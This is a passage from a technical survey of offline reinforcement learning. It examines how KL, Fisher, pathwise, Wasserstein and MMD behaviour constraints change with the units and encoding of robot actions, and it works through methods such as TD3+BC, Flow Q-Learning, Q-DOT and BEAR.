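The effect of rescaling follows from the formula, though Kostrikov and colleagues don't discuss it. If b = c·a, the gradient with respect to b is the gradient with respect to a divided by c, so the Fisher divergence is divided by c². In the running example, the two scores are 1 − a and −a, which differ by 1 everywhere.

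| Unit | Exact KL | KL with slope limited to 1 | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimetres | 0.5 | 0.095 | 100 |
| Centimetres | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Millimetres | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

A λ of 0.1 chosen for actions in centimetres has to become 10 if they are in millimetres. A distance penalty needs the opposite correction, a smaller coefficient, because its value grows when the units get smaller.

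If the encoding rescales different joints by different factors, no single λ can compensate for all of them. For example, if the shoulder (±90°) and the elbow (±10°) are both encoded as −1 to 1, the Fisher penalty weights a given slope per degree 81 times as heavily at the shoulder as at the elbow.

Nonlinear codes can change the divergence far more. Passing both policies of the running example through tanh raises their Fisher divergence from 1 to about 10,000. Most of the increase comes from rare displacements of around 5 cm, where tanh is nearly flat and a tiny change in the code corresponds to a large movement. An estimate from a few hundred samples would usually miss these displacements and come out much lower. In Fisher-BRC, Q must still predict the same returns in the new code, so the offset has to add back the log |F′(a)| that re-encoding subtracts from log β̂. The penalty then applies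 to the gradient of that term as well.

How much a wrong scale matters depends on how sensitive the method is to λ. In a one-dimensional toy problem, Kostrikov and colleagues found that λ made little difference. On simulated robots, however, training collapsed on most of the tested tasks with λ = 0, while λ = 1 kept the policy close to the data, which helped on expert datasets and hurt on mediocre ones. Dividing every action by about 3.2 would strengthen the penalty as much as raising λ from 0.1 to 1.

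### Diffusion policies and pathwise KL

A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in N steps. Such policies can represent several separate clusters of good actions, but the density of the final action is hard to compute, which rules out the usual estimate of KL. In *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the whole sequence of steps instead. Their algorithm, BDPO, first trains a diffusion model of β and then penalises the learned policy at every step for departing from this model.

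Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution whose mean comes from a network and whose standard deviation σₙ comes from a fixed schedule. The KL between the two policies' paths is therefore a sum of squared differences between means:

pathwise KL = E over π's paths of Σₙ ‖μₙ(π) − μₙ(β)‖² / (2σₙ²).

This penalty seems to depend on units as a squared distance does. If two policies differ by 1 mm in the mean of a single step, that step contributes 100 times as much to the penalty when actions are encoded in millimetres as when they are encoded in centimetres, because the numerical values of σₙ stay the same.

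The sum over all steps can still be invariant. Gao and colleagues show that as the steps become smaller and more numerous, pathwise KL approaches an integral of squared score differences, which amounts to adding up the Fisher divergences at every noise level. Suppose we add noise of variance v to both policies in the running example. In centimetres, the Fisher divergence starts at 1 and falls to 0.25 at v = 1. In millimetres, it starts at 0.01 and falls to 0.0025 at v = 100. If we plot Fisher divergence against v, half the area under the curve is 0.5 in both units, which is the true KL.

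This only works if the noise grows large enough compared with the actions. Stopping at v = 100 captures 99% of the KL in centimetres but only 50% in millimetres. (BDPO's schedule also shrinks the action while adding noise, so there the ratio of noise to remaining signal plays the part of v.)

Gao and colleagues prove that the pathwise penalty and the ordinary KL penalty have the same optimal action distribution. At the optimum, the paths of π and β are both exact reversals of the same noising process. Given the final action, the rest of the path therefore has the same distribution under both and adds nothing to the KL. Because the optimum under the ordinary KL penalty doesn't depend on coordinates, the pathwise optimum doesn't depend on the coordinates in which the algorithm adds noise.

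The theorem does not cover the penalty's value for other policies. Many paths lead to the same action, so by the data-processing inequality, the pathwise KL is at least as large as the KL between actions. For a half-trained policy whose steps don't reverse the noising of its own actions, the pathwise KL is larger, by an amount that depends on the encoding. The same applies to a final policy whose network can't represent the optimum.

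The proof also assumes that the noising process is reversed exactly, which normally distributed steps achieve only in the limit of many small steps. BDPO uses five steps on the simulated robots. Suppose the data contain two clusters of actions, at −1 and 1. At the stage where action and noise have equal weight, each cluster lies one noise standard deviation from zero, and the two overlap heavily. If the log records the same actions as −10 and 10, the clusters lie ten standard deviations from zero and barely overlap. The choice between clusters is then made at a much noisier stage, where a single coarse step may need a distribution with two peaks instead of a normal one.

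Gao and colleagues tested BDPO on two-dimensional toy datasets where the exact optimum is known. With 50 diffusion steps, its samples closely matched that optimum. Actions in these datasets reach ±4.5, so the team had to turn off the clipping to [−1, 1] that BDPO applies in the robot tasks. They did not vary the action coordinates within a task, and nobody has measured how far a five-step policy departs from the shared optimum when the action encoding changes.

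## Wasserstein constraints and the distance placed on actions

A Wasserstein constraint depends on its ground metric, the distance between individual actions. Most methods in this section use the Euclidean distance between encoded actions. Unlike KL, the constraint therefore accounts for how far actions depart from the data, but its value changes with the encoding.

The definition uses couplings. A coupling of π and β is a joint distribution over pairs of actions (a, a′) in which a by itself follows π and a′ by itself follows β. It amounts to a plan for moving π's probability onto β. With d as the ground metric,

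W1(π, β) = min over couplings of E[ d(a, a′) ]

W2(π, β)² = min over couplings of E[ d(a, a′)² ].

A transport plan may split the probability of a single action. If π always chooses one action and β chooses between two with equal frequency, the plan moves half of π's probability to each of β's two actions.

For one-dimensional actions, the optimal transport plan matches actions in order, so the lowest 1% of π's actions go to the lowest 1% of β's, and so on. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) uses this as a practical definition, with W1 as the average gap between matching percentiles. In the running example, every percentile of π lies 1 cm above the same percentile of β, so W1 and squared W2 are both 1.

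The displacements in the earlier dataset are 0 mm (98%), 1 mm (1%) and 80 mm (1%). The policies that always move 1 mm and always move 80 mm have the same KL from β, but their W1 distances from β are 1.77 mm and 79.2 mm. A policy that always moves 2 mm, which β never does, has an infinite KL and a W1 distance of 2.75 mm.

W1 also has a dual form, which replaces the search over couplings with a search over functions:

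W1(π, β) = max over g of [ E over a ~ π of g(a) − E over a ~ β of g(a) ]

where g ranges over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1, meaning that |g(a) − g(a′)| ≤ d(a, a′) for every pair. In the running example the best g is g(a) = a, and the difference in averages is again 1.

### Changing the unit

If every action is multiplied by a positive constant c, the couplings of the old policies correspond one-to-one with those of the new policies, and every distance becomes c times as long. The minimum over couplings is therefore c times as large for W1 and c² times as large for squared W2.

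Bellemare and colleagues call a divergence scale sensitive if multiplying the outcomes by c multiplies the divergence by at most some positive power of c. They prove that Wasserstein distances have this property and KL does not. They consider it an advantage because a scale-sensitive loss can penalise near misses less than large errors. But the same property makes the strength of a behaviour constraint depend on the units in which actions are logged.

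Dividing α by c for a W1 penalty, or by c² for a squared W2 penalty, cancels the effect of the change of unit. In the table, Q rises by 2 for each centimetre of forward movement. The last two columns give the weights equivalent to α = 1 when actions are measured in centimetres.

| Unit | W1 | Squared W2 | Slope of Q per unit | α on W1 | α on squared W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimetres | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
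| Centimetres | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Millimetres | 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

To see what happens without the correction, it helps to solve for the best policy. Training chooses π, and the Wasserstein distance then chooses the cheapest plan, so the two choices can be made together, one logged action at a time. The optimum moves each action a of β to the destination a′ that maximises

Q(a′) − α d(a, a′)²

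for squared W2, or the same expression with an unsquared distance for W1. A KL penalty instead leaves β's actions where they are and changes how often π takes them.

With squared W2, α = 1 and actions measured in centimetres, the best destination for an action a is a + 1, so the optimum is the π of the running example. If actions are measured in millimetres and α stays at 1, every action moves by 0.1 mm instead of 10 mm. With W1, whether an action moves at all depends on how the slope of Q compares with α. At α = 3, a slope of 2 per centimetre is too small, and π stays at β. In decimetres the same slope is 20 per unit, and every action moves forward until Q flattens out.

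Some changes of encoding need no correction. Shifting the origin, rotating the axes or swapping two coordinates leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, and so leaves W1 and W2 unchanged. Small errors also have little effect. If recalibrating a sensor moves each logged action by at most δ, W1 changes by at most δ, because the plan that moves every old code to its new code moves none of them further than δ. Clipping never increases a Wasserstein distance, because it never moves two codes further apart. In the running example, storing every displacement above 1 cm as 1 cm lowers W1 from 1 to about 0.68.

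### The slope of Q

If the slope of Q with respect to the action never exceeds L, then Q/L is one of the functions g in the dual form. It follows that

|E over π of Q − E over β of Q| ≤ L × W1(π, β).

In the running example, L is 2 per centimetre and W1 is 1 cm, so the expected values differ by at most 2, which is their actual difference. In millimetres, L is 0.2 per millimetre and W1 is 10 mm. Changing the unit multiplies W1 by some factor and divides L by the same factor, so the bound is the same in every unit.

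The bound also covers errors in Q, with L as the steepest slope of the error. It matches how networks fail better than the corresponding KL bound, which uses the full range of the error and does not depend on where the unfamiliar actions lie. But the slope can be very large. Suppose Q changes by 10 over the last millimetre before the hand touches a glass. L is then at least 100 per centimetre, and the Wasserstein bound for the running example is at least 100, whereas the total variation bound is 3.8 if Q lies between 0 and 10. Zhu and colleagues use the same argument for learned models of an environment, and warn that limiting the size of the rewards does not limit the slope of the value function. Anyone who relies on the bound has to argue separately that Q is smooth in the chosen metric.

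### Unequal and nonlinear rescaling

Rescaling coordinates by different factors changes which policies are close to β, and no choice of α or ε can reverse that. Suppose policy A adds 1 to the first coordinate of every action that β takes, and policy B adds 2 to the second. For a pure shift, W1 equals the length of the shift, so A is at distance 1 and B at distance 2. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 puts A at distance 10 and leaves B at 2.

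As in the earlier example of shoulder and elbow shifts, no limit ε can restore the old order. A penalty can't restore it either, because when A and B have the same expected Q, training selects A over B in the old encoding and B over A in the new one for every positive α.

When the shoulder (±90°) and the elbow (±10°) are both scaled to run from −1 to 1, a degree at the elbow counts nine times as much as a degree at the shoulder. Squaring W2 raises this to 81 times, whereas the Fisher penalty favours the shoulder.

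A nonlinear code can change which of two policies is closer to β, even when actions have only one coordinate. Suppose β always moves the hand 1 cm, A keeps it at 0 cm and B moves it 3 cm. In centimetres, A is closer to β, at a distance of 1 against 2 for B. If the log stores the tanh of the displacement, the codes for 0, 1 and 3 cm are 0, 0.76 and 0.995, so B is closer, at a distance of 0.23 against 0.76 for A.

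If the new encoding multiplies every distance between actions by a factor between m and M, W1 also changes by a factor between m and M. So if one policy is more than M/m times as far from β as another, it remains the farther of the two under the new encoding. The ratio M/m is 10 in the two-coordinate example. For tanh it has no upper limit, because tanh is almost flat for large displacements.

Re-encoding actions and computing Euclidean distance between the new codes is equivalent to keeping the old codes and changing the ground metric. If the ground metric is instead transformed along with the actions, so that every pair stays as far apart as before, no one-to-one re-encoding changes any Wasserstein distance. Someone still has to choose the distance between two physical movements, and using Euclidean distance between codes means accepting whatever distances the encoding gives. For example,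 if a wrist log contains both −10° and 350°, these codes are 360° apart even though they describe the same orientation.

Zhu and colleagues discuss a quadratic ground cost, (a − a′)ᵀ M (a − a′), in which the matrix M can weight one direction more than another. They introduce it for the position of a block that a gripper must grasp, where an error in one direction is harmless but an equal error at right angles makes the grasp fail. A Euclidean transport cost is the same for both errors. They also list the lack of systematic guidance on choosing the cost as an open problem for offline learning.

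### The cloning term in TD3+BC

A widely used offline algorithm contains a Wasserstein penalty without computing any transport plan. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an online algorithm with a deterministic policy, and added one term to its objective. Their TD3+BC trains the policy to maximise

E over (s, a) in the dataset of [ λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ].

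With several action coordinates, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the last term as a squared Euclidean norm, ‖π(s) − a‖².

A deterministic policy puts all its probability on the single action π(s), so only one coupling exists, the one that pairs π(s) with everything β does. Hence

W2(π, β)² = E over a ~ β of ‖π(s) − a‖²

and the cloning term, averaged over the dataset, is exactly this quantity averaged over states. Omura, Mukuta and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, point out the correspondence, and take TD3+BC's good results as a sign that action similarity is useful in a penalty.

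*Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) instead lists TD3+BC among the methods with a KL penalty. Both descriptions are defensible. If we treat π(s) as the mean of a normal policy with a fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence of β from that policy is the average of ‖π(s) − a‖²/(2σ²) over actions a drawn from β, plus a constant. The penalty keeps KL's invariance only if σ changes with the unit of action, and TD3+BC has no σ to change. Park and colleagues note that approximations such as a normal policy can make KL depend on the metric.

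Fujimoto and Gu did think about scale, but about the scale of the rewards. They set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, because Q depends on the size of the rewards whereas the cloning term is at most 4 when actions lie between −1 and 1. They also normalise the state features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and leave the actions as they are. Multiplying the actions by c multiplies the cloning term by c², which has the same effect as dividing λ by c². For actions between −10 and 10, the constant 2.5 would have to become 250. (*Improving TD3-BC* (2022) puts the weight on the cloning term instead, as an α, and that α would have to be divided by 100.)

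In Fujimoto and Gu's experiments, constants of 2 and 3 performed about equally well, but performance on some tasks began to drop at 1 and at 4. With Q held fixed and the constant kept at 2.5, enlarging the actions by a factor of 1.6 is equivalent to using a constant of 1, and shrinking them by a factor of about 1.3 is equivalent to using 4. So a change far smaller than a switch from radians to degrees could affect some tasks, although this is an inference from the formula, as they did not rescale the actions.

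The squared distance splits into two parts:

E over a ~ β of ‖π(s) − a‖² = ‖π(s) − mean of β‖² + variance of β.

Only the first part depends on π, so the penalty pulls the policy towards β's mean. Suppose half of the logged actions pass a glass 2 cm to its left and half pass it 2 cm to its right. Going straight ahead knocks the glass over but has the lowest penalty, 4, while copying either group has a penalty of 8.

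A nonlinear code also shifts the mean action. Suppose β moves the hand 0 cm or 3 cm with equal probability. If actions are encoded in centimetres, the penalty pulls the policy towards the mean, 1.5 cm. The tanh code maps the two actions to 0 and 0.995, and their mean, 0.4975, corresponds to 0.55 cm. Increasing α brings the policy closer to 0.55 cm but doesn't correct the target.

### Stochastic policies and one logged action per state

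A stochastic policy can follow both groups around the glass, but its Wasserstein distance from β is harder to estimate. With only one logged action per state, the obvious shortcut is to compute squared W2 between π and that action and then average over the data. For one-dimensional actions, the average is

(m_π − m_β)² + s_π² + s_β²

with m for means and s for standard deviations, whereas the true squared W2 between two normal policies is (m_π − m_β)² + (s_π − s_β)². In the running example the shortcut gives 3 and the true value is 1. If π becomes deterministic at 1 cm, the shortcut falls to 2 while the true value rises to 2. Training would therefore remove the randomness that it was supposed to preserve.

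Using more samples reduces the bias but does not remove it. Bellemare and colleagues prove that for any number of samples there are two distributions over {0, 1} for which the average gradient of the sampled loss differs from the true gradient by at least 2e⁻², or about 0.27. The sampled loss can also have its minimum in the wrong place. In one experiment they fitted a distribution over the values 0, 1 and 10 using one sample at a time, and the result had a larger true W1 distance from the target than the distribution that minimised KL. They propose using the Cramér distance instead, or the energy distance in several dimensions, which compares average distances between pairs of samples and does not have this bias. The energy distance still uses Euclidean distances, so multiplying the actions by c multiplies the energy distance by c.

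The usual alternative is to use a discriminator, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiments, but Bellemare and colleagues conjecture that the bias remains with a discriminator when the number of samples is fixed. Two more recent methods use neither a discriminator nor the one-action shortcut.

### Flow Q-Learning

Park and colleagues first train a flow policy to imitate the data. To choose an action, this policy draws noise z from a standard normal distribution and moves it through the action space in ten small steps, using velocities that a network predicts. The resulting action is μ_β(s, z). A flow can represent several groups of actions, but training it to maximise Q requires backpropagating through all ten steps, which is slow and often unstable.

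Flow Q-Learning therefore leaves the flow as an imitation of β and trains another network, μ_π(s, z), that turns noise into an action in one step. This network is the learned policy, and its training minimises

E over s, z of [ −Q(s, μ_π(s, z)) + α ‖μ_π(s, z) − μ_β(s, z)‖² ].

The squared term is a distillation loss, which trains one network to reproduce another's output. Park and colleagues show that it is at least as large as the squared W2 between the two policies. Feeding the same noise z to both networks produces one action from each policy, and these pairs define a coupling. The distillation loss is the expected squared distance under this coupling, while squared W2 is the minimum over all couplings. The bound concerns the distance to the flow model, not to β, and the gap can be large. If the flow outputs z and the one-step policy outputs −z, both policies are standard normal and W2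 is zero, but the distillation loss is 4.

Multiplying the actions by c multiplies the distillation loss by c², provided that the flow still pairs each noise sample with the same physical action. Park and colleagues call α the most important setting and retune it for each environment, which they attribute to differences in dataset quality. *GoldenStart* (2026) and *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) both build on Flow Q-Learning and keep its distillation loss, so they also depend on the unit used for actions.

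Flow Q-Learning came first or close to first on most of 73 simulated tasks. Park and colleagues suggest that a metric-aware penalty "potentially" generalises better across similar actions, but their comparisons don't test this. The closest baseline, FBRAC, uses the same networks and is tuned separately for each environment, but it sends gradients back through the flow and uses the flow's ordinary imitation loss as its penalty. Flow Q-Learning scored 60 to FBRAC's 16 on a task with a four-legged robot and a ball, 29 to 15 on moving two cubes, and 52 to 50 on tasks with a simulated hand. Park and colleagues credit the gains to the easier route for the gradients, which seems likely, but the penalty also differs, and neither difference is in the ground metric.

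### Q-DOT and optimal transport maps

Omura and colleagues' method, Q-DOT, goes further and makes the squared W2 exact, using Brenier's theorem. By this theorem, if β has a density and both policies have finite variance, exactly one transport plan minimizes the expected squared Euclidean distance. This plan sends each action a of β to a single destination T(a), and T is the gradient of a convex function ψ. In one dimension, T is therefore increasing, which agrees with the percentile rule. In the running example, T(a) = a + 1, which is the derivative of ψ(a) = a²/2 + a.

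Q-DOT uses the theorem in reverse. For any convex ψ, the map ∇ψ turns β into some policy and is the optimal transport plan from β to that policy, so Q-DOT does not need to search over couplings.

1. A network represents ψ(s, a). It is an input-convex network, in which each hidden unit applies a convex, non-decreasing function to a sum of the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, plus a linear term in the input. These operations preserve convexity, so ψ stays convex in a throughout training.
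2. The policy π^ψ takes a logged action a and moves it to ∇ₐψ(s, a). Its squared W2 from β is the average of ‖a − ∇ₐψ(s, a)‖².
3. Training adjusts ψ to maximise E over (s, a) in the dataset of [ Q(s, ∇ₐψ(s, a)) − α ‖a − ∇ₐψ(s, a)‖² ]. One logged action per state is enough, because the penalty is now an ordinary average over the data.
4. The map needs a logged action as its input, which is not available when the robot is running. Another policy therefore learns to imitate the moved actions, giving more weight to those with a high estimated advantage over the state's average value.

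The estimates of Q come from implicit Q-learning (IQL), an existing offline algorithm that learns values from logged actions only.

Restricting ψ to convex functions does not, in principle, exclude the optimal map. For a fixed Q, the best destination of a is the a′ that maximises Q(a′) − α‖a − a′‖². Expanding the square gives an expression that is linear in a for each a′, apart from a term −α‖a‖² that doesn't affect the choice of a′. The maximum of these linear functions is convex in a, and its gradient is 2α times the best destination, so the optimal map is the gradient of a convex function.

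This exactness holds only for π^ψ and only under the Euclidean metric of one encoding. The robot runs the imitating policy, whose distance from β is not computed. When actions have several coordinates, rescaling them unequally generally means that the gradient of a convex function is no longer such a gradient, so the old transport plan is no longer optimal. For example, making the first coordinate ten times as large turns a linear map with matrix rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) into one with rows (2, 10) and (0.1, 2), but a matrix has to be symmetric to be the gradient of a convex function.

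Omura and colleagues tested Q-DOT on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets with normalised scores. They compared it with AdvW, a method they built that uses a discriminator to penalise W1. They trained the discriminator as in Wu and colleagues' code and gave AdvW the same IQL value learning as Q-DOT. The totals below cover nine locomotion datasets, six datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, and three in which an arm operates kitchen appliances.

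| Domain | AdvW | IQL | Q-DOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 480.1 | 692.4 | 712.4 |
| Antmaze | 243.3 | 378.0 | 382.0 |
| Kitchen | 50.4 | 159.8 | 178.3 |

(AdvW's nine locomotion scores actually add up to 484.4, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

AdvW's failure is weak evidence against W1 as a constraint. On the kitchen tasks, AdvW scored a third of plain imitation's 154.5, so its penalty evidently did not keep the policy near the data. Omura and colleagues blame adversarial training, and note that discriminator-based f-divergences did similarly badly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. That explanation is reasonable, but AdvW also differs from Q-DOT in using W1 rather than squared W2 and in how it extracts the final policy.

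The comparison with IQL is a better test of whether the transport step helps, since both methods learn Q in the same way. Q-DOT scores higher on 12 of the 18 datasets, but much of its lead comes from one kitchen dataset (71.3 against 46.3) and one locomotion dataset (76.7 against 66.3). On another kitchen dataset it scores lower (42.9 against 51.0). The improvement looks real but modest, given that the IQL scores come from the original publication rather than a new run. As hoped, Q-DOT also moved actions further in low-reward trajectories than in high-reward ones for two of the simulated robots, but this pattern was much less clear for HalfCheetah.

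The α values used in experiments by Omura and colleagues illustrate the scaling law. For Q-DOT, they searched up to α = 400 because squaring differences below 1 made the penalty extremely small, and they chose 20 for locomotion and antmaze and 400 for kitchen. For AdvW, they began with Wu and colleagues' range of 0.3 to 30 and added 100, 225 and 400 when the policy's actions strayed far from the data. The larger values didn't help, and the selected ones (3, 1 and 30) all lie in the original range. If the same actions had been logged as percentages, from −100 to 100, Q-DOT would have needed an α of 0.002 instead of 20, well outside any range in the study.

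### Transport without a distance penalty

Some of the later methods in Zhu and colleagues' survey use optimal transport but do not penalise distance between actions. Partial Policy Learning, from 2024, sets the cost of choosing an action to −Q and starts from a transport problem in which the policy may use any part of the data at most w ≥ 1 times as often as the data do. For a single state, this means π(a) ≤ w β(a), the cap on the density ratio from the discussion of KL, so one-to-one maps of the actions leave this ideal problem unchanged. The algorithm follows the ideal problem only loosely, because it trains a deterministic policy, which cannot satisfy the cap when β is continuous. Zhu and colleagues also caution that the algorithm's objective is not an exact reformulation of such a constraint.

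An unbalanced version from 2021, which allows probability to appear or disappear for a penalty, uses negative reward as the transport cost and KL to penalise changes in how often the policy visits each state and how often it takes each action overall. It doesn't need a ground metric on actions either. Its action term is weak because an action can be common in the data as a whole but never appear in the current state.

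Value gradient flow, from 2026, has no explicit penalty. It starts with a set of sampled actions and moves them uphill on Q for a limited number of steps, while a kernel keeps them from collapsing onto one another. Limiting the movement keeps the policy near its starting point. Each step is proportional to the gradient of Q, so the physical distance moved depends on the unit used for actions. If Q rises by 2 per centimetre and the step size is 0.1, a single action moves 0.2 cm per step. In millimetres the gradient is 0.2, so the action moves 0.02 mm, a hundredth of the physical distance. To compensate, the step size has to grow by c², here 100, and the kernel's length scale has to be adjusted too.

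## MMD constraints and the choice of kernel and bandwidth

Like a Wasserstein distance, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on how far apart actions are, but it first converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, which levels off near 0 once two actions are far enough apart. Changing the unit in which actions are measured multiplies every W1 distance by the same factor, but it can raise the MMD between one pair of policies and lower it between another.

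The function that converts distances into similarities is the kernel, k(x, y). Offline methods mostly use one of two:

Gaussian: k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2σ²) )

Laplacian: k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖ / σ )

Identical actions have a similarity of 1. At a distance equal to the bandwidth σ, the similarity is 0.61 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.37 for the Laplacian. Squared MMD compares the average similarity within each policy with the average similarity between them:

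MMD²(π, β) = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′)

where x and x′ are independent actions from π, and y and y′ are independent actions from β. With either kernel, MMD is zero only if the two policies are identical, and its square never exceeds 2.

Like W1, MMD has a dual form. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, define it as the largest difference between the expected values of f under π and under β, where f ranges over functions whose norm is at most 1. The norm comes from the kernel and measures, roughly, how large and how wiggly a function is. (Xu and colleagues compare distributions of states, but the definition is the same for actions.) They liken f to a discriminator, but the best f has an exact formula, so MMD needs no adversarial training. The definition implies that the expected values of Q under π and β differ by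 at most the norm of Q times the MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, this bound is useless if Q jumps where the hand touches a glass, because a function with a jump has an infinite norm.

Both kernels depend on actions only through ‖x − y‖/σ, so shifting or rotating the action coordinates leaves MMD unchanged. Multiplying all the coordinates by a constant also leaves it unchanged if σ is multiplied by the same constant, either by hand or by a rule that sets σ from the data. Papers usually report σ as a fixed number, which ties the value to the action encoding they used.

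### BEAR's policy update

BEAR made MMD a standard choice in offline reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues chose it because an algorithm can estimate it from samples, without the density of either policy. For n actions xᵢ from π and m actions yⱼ from β, the estimate is

(1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′)

where each sum runs over all pairs, including the pairing of a sample with itself. BEAR uses it as follows:

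1. BEAR first fits a clone of β, a normal distribution followed by tanh.
2. For each state in a batch, it draws four or five actions from π and as many from the clone, and estimates the MMD between the two sets.
3. It changes π to raise the expected Q, using the lowest of several Q-networks, and to lower α times the MMD.
4. It adjusts α to enforce the limit of ε = 0.05 on the average MMD. The logarithm of α has to stay between −5 and 10, so α can reach about 22,000.

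To train the Q-networks, BEAR draws several actions at the next state from a slowly updated copy of π. It scores each action by a weighted average of the lowest and highest Q-network outputs and uses the action with the highest score. When the robot runs, BEAR draws several actions from π and executes the one with the highest Q.

The MMD in step 2 compares latent actions, before tanh squashes them into the range from −1 to 1. This choice of encoding changes the distances between actions. The commands 0 and 0.09 are about 0.09 apart in latent coordinates, whereas 0.90 and 0.99 are about 1.17 apart. Kumar and colleagues report that latent actions worked better, and suggest this is because the gradient almost vanishes where tanh is flat. They give no numbers, but this is a rare comparison of the same constraint in two encodings.

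### One policy in three units

If c is the factor that converts the running example's centimetres into the logged unit, a Gaussian kernel gives

MMD² = [ 2σ / √(σ² + 2c²) ] × [ 1 − exp( −c² / (2(σ² + 2c²)) ) ].

optimiz-r's *Generative calibration*, a page of software documentation, offers the general formula for two normal distributions as a reference value for testing code. With σ fixed at 1, the results are:

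| Unit | Similarity within each policy | Similarity between policies | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimetres | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.0097 |
| Centimetres | 0.577 | 0.489 | 0.177 |
| Millimetres | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.031 |

In decimetres, all actions are similar to each other, so the difference between the policies has little effect on squared MMD. In millimetres, even two actions from the same policy are usually dissimilar, so both averages are close to zero. Squared MMD grows in proportion to c² while the codes are small compared with σ, peaks near c = 1 and then falls in proportion to 1/c. As a result, π satisfies a limit of 0.05 on squared MMD in decimetres and millimetres, but not in centimetres.

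KL is 0.5 in all three rows, and W1 increases tenfold with each row. An engineer who knows that W1 was too strict in one unit can at least predict which way to correct it. With MMD, the direction of the correction depends on which side of the peak the data lie.

### Wide bandwidths

If σ is much larger than any distance between actions, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²). Substituting this into the formula for squared MMD gives

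MMD² ≈ − [ E‖x − x′‖² − 2 E‖x − y‖² + E‖y − y′‖² ] / (2σ²).

For one-dimensional actions with means m and variances V, the three averages are 2V_π, V_π + V_β + (m_π − m_β)² and 2V_β. The variances cancel, which leaves

MMD² ≈ (m_π − m_β)² / σ².

A wide Gaussian kernel constrains the mean action and little else. If the means are equal, the largest remaining term in the squared MMD for policies that are symmetric about that mean is 3(V_π − V_β)²/(4σ⁴). With σ = 20, such policies with variances of 1 and 2 have a squared MMD of about 0.000005. The MMD is still nonzero for any two different policies, but it can be too small to affect training.

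The earlier example, in which β passes a glass 2 cm to its left or 2 cm to its right, shows why this matters. With σ = 20 cm, a policy that always goes left has a squared MMD of 0.0099, while one that goes straight into the glass has 0.00007. The Gaussian kernel prefers the collision for every σ above about 1.8 cm. If σ is fixed at 1, the preferred action depends on the unit of the log:

| Unit | Squared MMD, always left | Squared MMD, straight ahead |
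|---|---|---|
| Decimetres | 0.038 | 0.0012 |
| Centimetres | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| Millimetres | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Switching between decimetres and centimetres changes the order of the two policies, so only retuning σ, not α or ε, can undo the change of unit.

A wide Laplacian kernel behaves differently. It is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖/σ, which gives

MMD² ≈ [ 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖ ] / σ.

The bracketed term is the energy distance, which Bellemare and colleagues proposed as an alternative to a sampled Wasserstein loss. elicito's *Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)*, another documentation page, lists −‖x − y‖ as a separate kernel that has no bandwidth. The energy distance is sensitive to spread and shape as well as to the mean. In the running example it is 0.54 cm, so a Laplacian kernel with σ = 20 cm gives a squared MMD of about 0.025, ten times the Gaussian value of 0.0025.

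Changing the unit multiplies squared MMD by approximately c for a wide Laplacian kernel and c² for a wide Gaussian kernel, so dividing α by the same factor nearly restores the old optimum. If BEAR's limit applies to MMD rather than its square, these factors become √c and c.

Neither kernel corrects for unequal rescaling of the coordinates, because both use Euclidean distance with a single σ, which scales every coordinate by the same factor.

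A very small σ can leave the constraint with no usable gradient to pull the policy back. If π has moved ten bandwidths away from all of β's actions, the Gaussian similarity between them is about 10⁻²², and moving π slightly closer makes no measurable difference. A wide kernel avoids this problem, which is a good practical reason to use one even though it is insensitive to shape.

### The defaults in released code

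Kumar and colleagues used σ = 10 for three of their simulated robots and σ = 20 for Walker2d with the Laplacian kernel, and report that 20 worked in all cases. For the Gaussian kernel they give σ = 20 in one passage, but in another they describe the values 10 and 20 as variances, σ². The open-source library d3rlpy documents a Gaussian kernel for its version of BEAR, with a default σ of 20, a limit of 0.05 and four action samples. (The documented formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent. This is presumably a misprint, since without it, similarity would increase with distance.)

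All of these bandwidths are wide compared with an action range of −1 to 1, where two values of one coordinate differ by at most 2. They are usually wide for latent actions too, because a command of 0.999 corresponds to a latent value of only 3.8.

Sources also differ on whether the limit applies to MMD or to its square. BEAR's stated objective limits MMD, while d3rlpy's documentation labels the formula for squared MMD as MMD. Xu and colleagues likewise equate their dual definition with the squared formula. A limit of 0.05 on squared MMD corresponds to a limit of about 0.22 on MMD.

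The next table shows the largest distance d between two deterministic policies that satisfies the limit under each reading. The squared MMD between the policies is 2(1 − k), where k is the similarity at distance d. The sample estimate is exact because all samples from a policy are equal.

| Kernel | 0.05 as a limit on squared MMD | 0.05 as a limit on MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
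| Gaussian, σ² = 20 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Laplacian, σ = 20 | 0.51 | 0.025 |
| Laplacian, σ = 10 | 0.25 | 0.013 |

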